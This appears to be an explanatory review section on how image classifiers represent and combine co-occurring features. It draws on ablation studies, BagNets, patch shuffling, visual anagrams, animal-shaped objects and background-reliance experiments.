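Suppose each network stores n features in m neurons. Let G be the table of dot products between all its feature directions, including each direction with itself. For uncorrelated features, two common measures of similarity between networks, representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, both approach the cosine between the two networks' tables:

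similarity = Σᵢⱼ Gᵃᵢⱼ Gᵇᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ (Gᵃᵢⱼ)² × Σᵢⱼ (Gᵇᵢⱼ)² )

If both networks' feature directions are random, their similarity is roughly m/(m + n), where m is the number of neurons and n is the number of features. Two networks that each store the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons would have a similarity of only about 0.09. In simulations, some pairs of networks with only partly matching features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because they had more neurons.

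Correlated features made the small models described earlier agree more, so agreement between larger networks could help to show whether co-occurrence shapes their arrangements.

Liu and colleagues also compared trained vision models, including versions of CLIP and DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's dictionary activations were better than its raw activations at predicting the other model's activations. They interpret this as a sign that the models share features but arrange them differently. But part of the improvement may come from the training, because they trained a shared dictionary to rebuild each model's activations from the other's as well as from its own.

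Liu and colleagues also assume in their mathematics that features are uncorrelated, though they acknowledge that real features co-occur, which could make the arrangements in different networks more alike. Their comparison gives one overall score for each pair of models. Testing the effect of bundles would require comparing individual angles, for example to see whether fur and ears consistently overlap less than fur and doors across networks.

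## Does a classifier use the features of a bundle together?

Image classifiers use several features of a bundle to choose one label. Many convolutional networks mainly add up the evidence from separate parts and depend little on how the parts are arranged, while some newer models depend heavily on the arrangement. Classifiers can also use an animal's surroundings, because grass may co-occur with cows as reliably as ears do.

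### What "together" can mean

A network can combine two features in several ways. The table gives made-up dog scores for three networks: one adds the contributions of fur and ears, one gives a high score only when both are present, and one gives a high score when either is present. All three give a score of 0 when neither is present.

| Rule | Fur only | Ears only | Both | Loss from removing each alone, summed | Loss from removing both at once |
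|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Requires both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Accepts either | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Removing only the ears can be misleading, because under the last rule it changes nothing, even though the network would depend on the ears in a photograph that hid the fur. To tell the rules apart, researchers have to compare the loss from removing each feature separately with the loss from removing them together.

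### Removing the units that matter most to a class

Bau and colleagues measured how much accuracy their VGG-16 scene classifier lost when they removed units together. For each of its 365 classes, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy the network lost when they set each unit to zero on its own. They ranked the units on training photographs and tested the removals on other photographs.

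For "ski resort", the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes (guessing gives 50 percent) and how often it chose the right label from all 365.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
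| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units account for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

The change in overall accuracy is small partly because overall accuracy is an average. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) points out that, when every class has the same number of test photographs, the overall loss is the average of the losses for each class. Misclassifying every photograph in one of 365 classes would therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so other classes must have lost some accuracy too. This makes sense if those classes also use the detectors for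 snow and trees.

The result shows that a classifier can depend on several co-occurring features for one label, much as recognizing dog breeds depended on face-selective units in the AlexNet experiment. But the four features are mostly whole objects and surroundings, not parts of one object. The joint loss also doesn't show whether the network adds up the evidence from the four features or requires a combination of them.

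### A classifier that can only add

Brendel and Bethge built a network whose rule for combining distant parts is known in advance. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50 so that each output of its last convolutional layer depends on only one small square of the image. They called the result a BagNet. It classifies a photograph in three steps:

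1. Turn each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers, without using anything outside the patch.
2. Take weighted sums of these numbers to get a score for every class.
3. Average the scores over all patches and choose the class with the highest average.

The network can combine fur and ears in complicated ways only if both are in the same patch. Otherwise, it can only add the patches' scores. It also ignores where the patches are, so a dog's ear counts as much below its feet as on its head.

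This is enough for fairly accurate classification. The table combines top-5 figures from Brendel and Bethge with top-1 figures from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). The photographs are 224 pixels wide.

| Patch width | Share of the image in one patch | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
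| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% | Not reported |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% | 80.5% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% | 87.6% |

The version with 17-pixel patches matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. A classifier can therefore reach that accuracy by detecting parts and adding up the evidence, without checking that an animal's parts belong to one body.

Because a BagNet scores each patch separately, researchers can see which patches produced a label. Eyes and legs were important for animals. Beaks were important for flamingos, so the network could confuse flamingos with storks. For the tench, a large fish, some of the strongest evidence came from human fingers in front of a greenish background, because people often hold the fish up for the camera.

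Brendel and Bethge give the example of an image of five unconnected wheels. A model that adds up evidence would get more evidence for "bike" from this image than from an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because it doesn't require a frame or a saddle.

### Do ordinary networks also add?

A BagNet shows what adding can achieve, not what ordinary networks do. To test those, Brendel and Bethge masked spaced-out patches covering about a quarter of each image, first one at a time and then all at once. If ℓ is the score for a class, a network that only adds must satisfy

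ℓ(original) − ℓ(all masked) = Σᵢ [ℓ(original) − ℓ(patch i masked)]

The fur and ears table compares separate and joint losses. In the same comparison for VGG-16, the two were closely related when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, so distant parts interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

Brendel and Bethge measured the agreement between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses by correlation. The correlation would be perfect even if the joint loss were always twice that sum. A high correlation therefore shows that the separate losses predict the joint loss, but not that they add up to it.

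A second test supports the same conclusion about VGG-16. It used a texture-synthesis method to scramble photographs while roughly preserving the statistics of their local features. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent.

### Shuffling the pieces

Recognising which parts are present is different from recognising how they are arranged. Some circuits in InceptionV1 encode arrangement, such as the car detector that requires windows above wheels, but a network can contain such circuits without needing them to classify most photographs.

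Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 photographs from 16 broad categories. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid gives pieces about 75 pixels wide, and a 6-by-6 grid about 37. In a separate test, they smoothed away fine texture while keeping most edges. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

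| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The coarse shuffle comes closer to testing whether a classifier uses the features of a bundle together, because it leaves many parts whole but puts them in the wrong places. It reduced accuracy only slightly, although choosing among 16 broad categories may require less detail than choosing among 1,000 classes.

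The fine shuffle did much more harm to the ResNet-50 with basic training. BagNets succeed with even smaller patches, but they are trained on small patches from the start, and their patches overlap, so most small parts fall inside some patch. Shuffling cuts through ears and eyes and creates false edges where the pieces meet. The damage therefore suggests that the ResNet-50 depends on intact local shapes, but not necessarily on the layout of the whole animal.

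Burgert and colleagues use these results to dispute an influential 2019 claim by Geirhos and colleagues that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and recorded which label the network chose. Burgert and colleagues object that the added textures contained pieces of shape and covered the background as well as the object. Their own method is also limited, because smoothing doesn't remove all texture, and some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble shuffling, which could make networks more tolerant of it.

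### The same pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network can't pass by counting parts. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both images. Random guessing among the nine categories would succeed on one pair in 81, or 1.2 percent. A network that ignored arrangement completely would score zero because it would give both images the same label.

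| Model | Pairs recognised | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% | Not reported |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2 | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and captions | 77.8% | 75.0% |

The label-trained transformer and SigLIP have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. Ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a classifier uses arrangement. The best of the 86 models came close to human performance. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 72 pairs, so small differences between models may not mean much.

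Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2 combines the pieces by restricting which patches could exchange information, one layer at a time. In the middle layers, limiting exchanges to patches at most one or two steps apart greatly reduced the number of pairs DINOv2 recognised. Allowing only exchanges between more distant patches had little effect. The same restrictions had less effect on the label-trained transformer, which recognised fewer pairs to begin with.

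These results suggest that similar models such as SigLIP and CLIP use the arrangement of parts, but in the shuffling test a CLIP model kept 76 percent of its accuracy on finely shuffled photographs, which suggests that they can do without it. Both can be true if either kind of evidence, the parts or their arrangement, can be enough for a model, as in the last row of the fur and ears table. In an ordinary photograph, the parts and their arrangement support the same label, so a model can lose one and still classify the photograph correctly. In the wolf and elephant images, only the arrangement distinguishes the two labels.

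The test is also limited as evidence about bundles because its pieces are arbitrary squares from artificial paintings, not ears or eyes. The same piece may look like part of a trunk in one image and part of a leg in the other. The test shows that a model uses the overall arrangement, but not that it first detects an animal's parts and then checks their positions. Doshi and colleagues leave the question of how models combine parts to future work.

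### Cow-shaped mugs

Researchers can use objects that look like animals to test whether some animal features are enough for a network to treat an image as an animal. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used nine sets of three photographs. Each set showed an animal, an ordinary object and an object shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

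The researchers recorded the final outputs of VGG-19 and GoogLeNet for all 27 photographs and calculated how much the outputs differed between every pair of photographs. They then correlated these differences with two predicted patterns, one that groups cow mugs with ordinary mugs because neither is alive, and another that groups cow mugs with cows because they look alike.

| | Correlation with grouping by what it is | Correlation with grouping by what it looks like |
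|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| People's similarity judgements | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Both networks grouped the cow mug with the mug. But in the parts of the human visual cortex that represent objects, activity for cow mugs was closer to activity for cows than to activity for mugs.

Eyes, a mouth and limbs were therefore not enough to make these networks treat an object as an animal. But this doesn't show that the networks need the whole bundle. A cow mug has no fur, and its handle is evidence for a mug. A network that adds up the evidence from each feature could reach the same answer if the evidence for a mug outweighed the evidence for an animal. The sets also test how similar the networks' outputs are overall, not whether the networks labelled each mug correctly.

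Some evidence suggests that networks detect the animal-like features but don't use them to choose the label. In both of Bracci and colleagues' networks, grouping by appearance was strongest in a late layer (a correlation of about 0.2) and fell back to zero by the output. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) went further by retraining the last two layers of an AlexNet in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*.

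A network trained to label animal-shaped objects as animals also grouped new examples with animals. The correlation with that grouping was 0.57, compared with 0.16 for grouping them with objects. Training didn't change the earlier layers, so they must already have carried enough information to tell a cow-shaped mug from a plain one. Training the network to separate real animals from ordinary objects, without any animal-shaped objects, didn't have this effect, and neither did training it on faces and bodies. How the network uses part of a bundle seems to depend on the labels it has learned as well as the features it can detect.

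### Grass, beaches and fields

Co-occurrence alone doesn't distinguish parts of a cow, such as its ears, from the grass under it. If grass appears in most photographs of cows and few photographs of anything else, a network can reduce its training errors by using grass to recognize cows.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested how well networks recognise animals in new locations. It used images from 20 camera traps, which photograph wildlife from fixed positions, so training images from a few of them repeat the same backgrounds. The networks generalised poorly, and classifiers did worse than systems that first locate the animal. In a separate example, a recognition system identified cows in Alpine pastures but not on a beach. For one beach photograph, its labels included "mammal" with a confidence of 0.96 and "beach" with 0.94, but not "cow".

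A new location can also change the lighting and viewing angle. Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. In one set of images, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and in another, from a photograph of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures reliance on the background. Both sets contain pasted objects, so unnatural edges affect them equally.

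Xiao and colleagues found that a mismatched background could make networks misclassify an object, and that networks could often predict the label from the background alone. The second result is weaker evidence that networks rely on the background, because a network might use it only when there is no object to recognise.

The answer varies between datasets and models. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested convolutional networks on image patches that were mostly background, taken from eight datasets of agricultural photographs. On one dataset, WeedCrop, average accuracy fell only from 92.2 percent on whole photographs to 91.1 percent on the patches. On another, OpenSprayer, it fell from 93.4 to 70.2 percent. Accuracy on the patches was above chance for six of the eight datasets. Some patches still contained pieces of plant, which may account for some of this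 accuracy.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) removed the background from each image. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, still classified 97.1 percent of the images correctly, about the same as with the original backgrounds. A classifier made from an image generator was correct on 81.3 percent, lower than its accuracy on the original images. This classifier chooses the label that lets the generator rebuild the image with the smallest total error. A large background adds error from many pixels, so it can affect the choice more than the object does.

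OpenCLIP's result shows that it didn't need the background, but a misleading background could still affect it. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, CounterAnimal, that compares real photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds. Examples that were hard for one family of models trained on images and captions were also hard for others, so an unusual background can make classification harder for more than one model.

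Classifiers that make more use of arrangement may rely less on background. Among the models Doshi and colleagues tested, those that recognised more of the rearranged pairs also tended to depend more on the object than on its background in Xiao and colleagues' images, with a correlation of 0.76. The models also differ in training data and design, so this doesn't show that using arrangement reduces reliance on background.

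### Features that are active away from the object

A heatmap can highlight the background even when the network isn't using the background. Fel and colleagues found an example while examining which dictionary entries in DINOv2 matter most for ImageNet labels. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the top three entries included what they called an "Elsewhere" feature, which was active almost everywhere except on the animal.

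A rabbit's Elsewhere feature depends on the rabbit's presence, although a map of the feature would highlight the surrounding grass and suggest that the classifier was recognising grass. When Fel and colleagues masked the rabbit, the feature disappeared, even though the grass was still there. A vision transformer can produce this feature because its layers pass information from the rabbit's patches to the other patches.

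Fel and colleagues scored the importance of these features by multiplying each entry's average activation by its weight for the class. An entry that is active on most of the background can therefore score highly even if it contributes little on any one patch. The published examples also don't show how many classes have such a feature.

The location of an activation is weak evidence about its cause. In a BagNet, a high score on a patch must come from that patch. But in DINOv2, deleting the Elsewhere feature could lower the score for "rabbit" by removing evidence that came from the rabbit itself. To find out whether the classifier uses the grass, researchers would have to change the grass in the photograph while leaving the rabbit in place.
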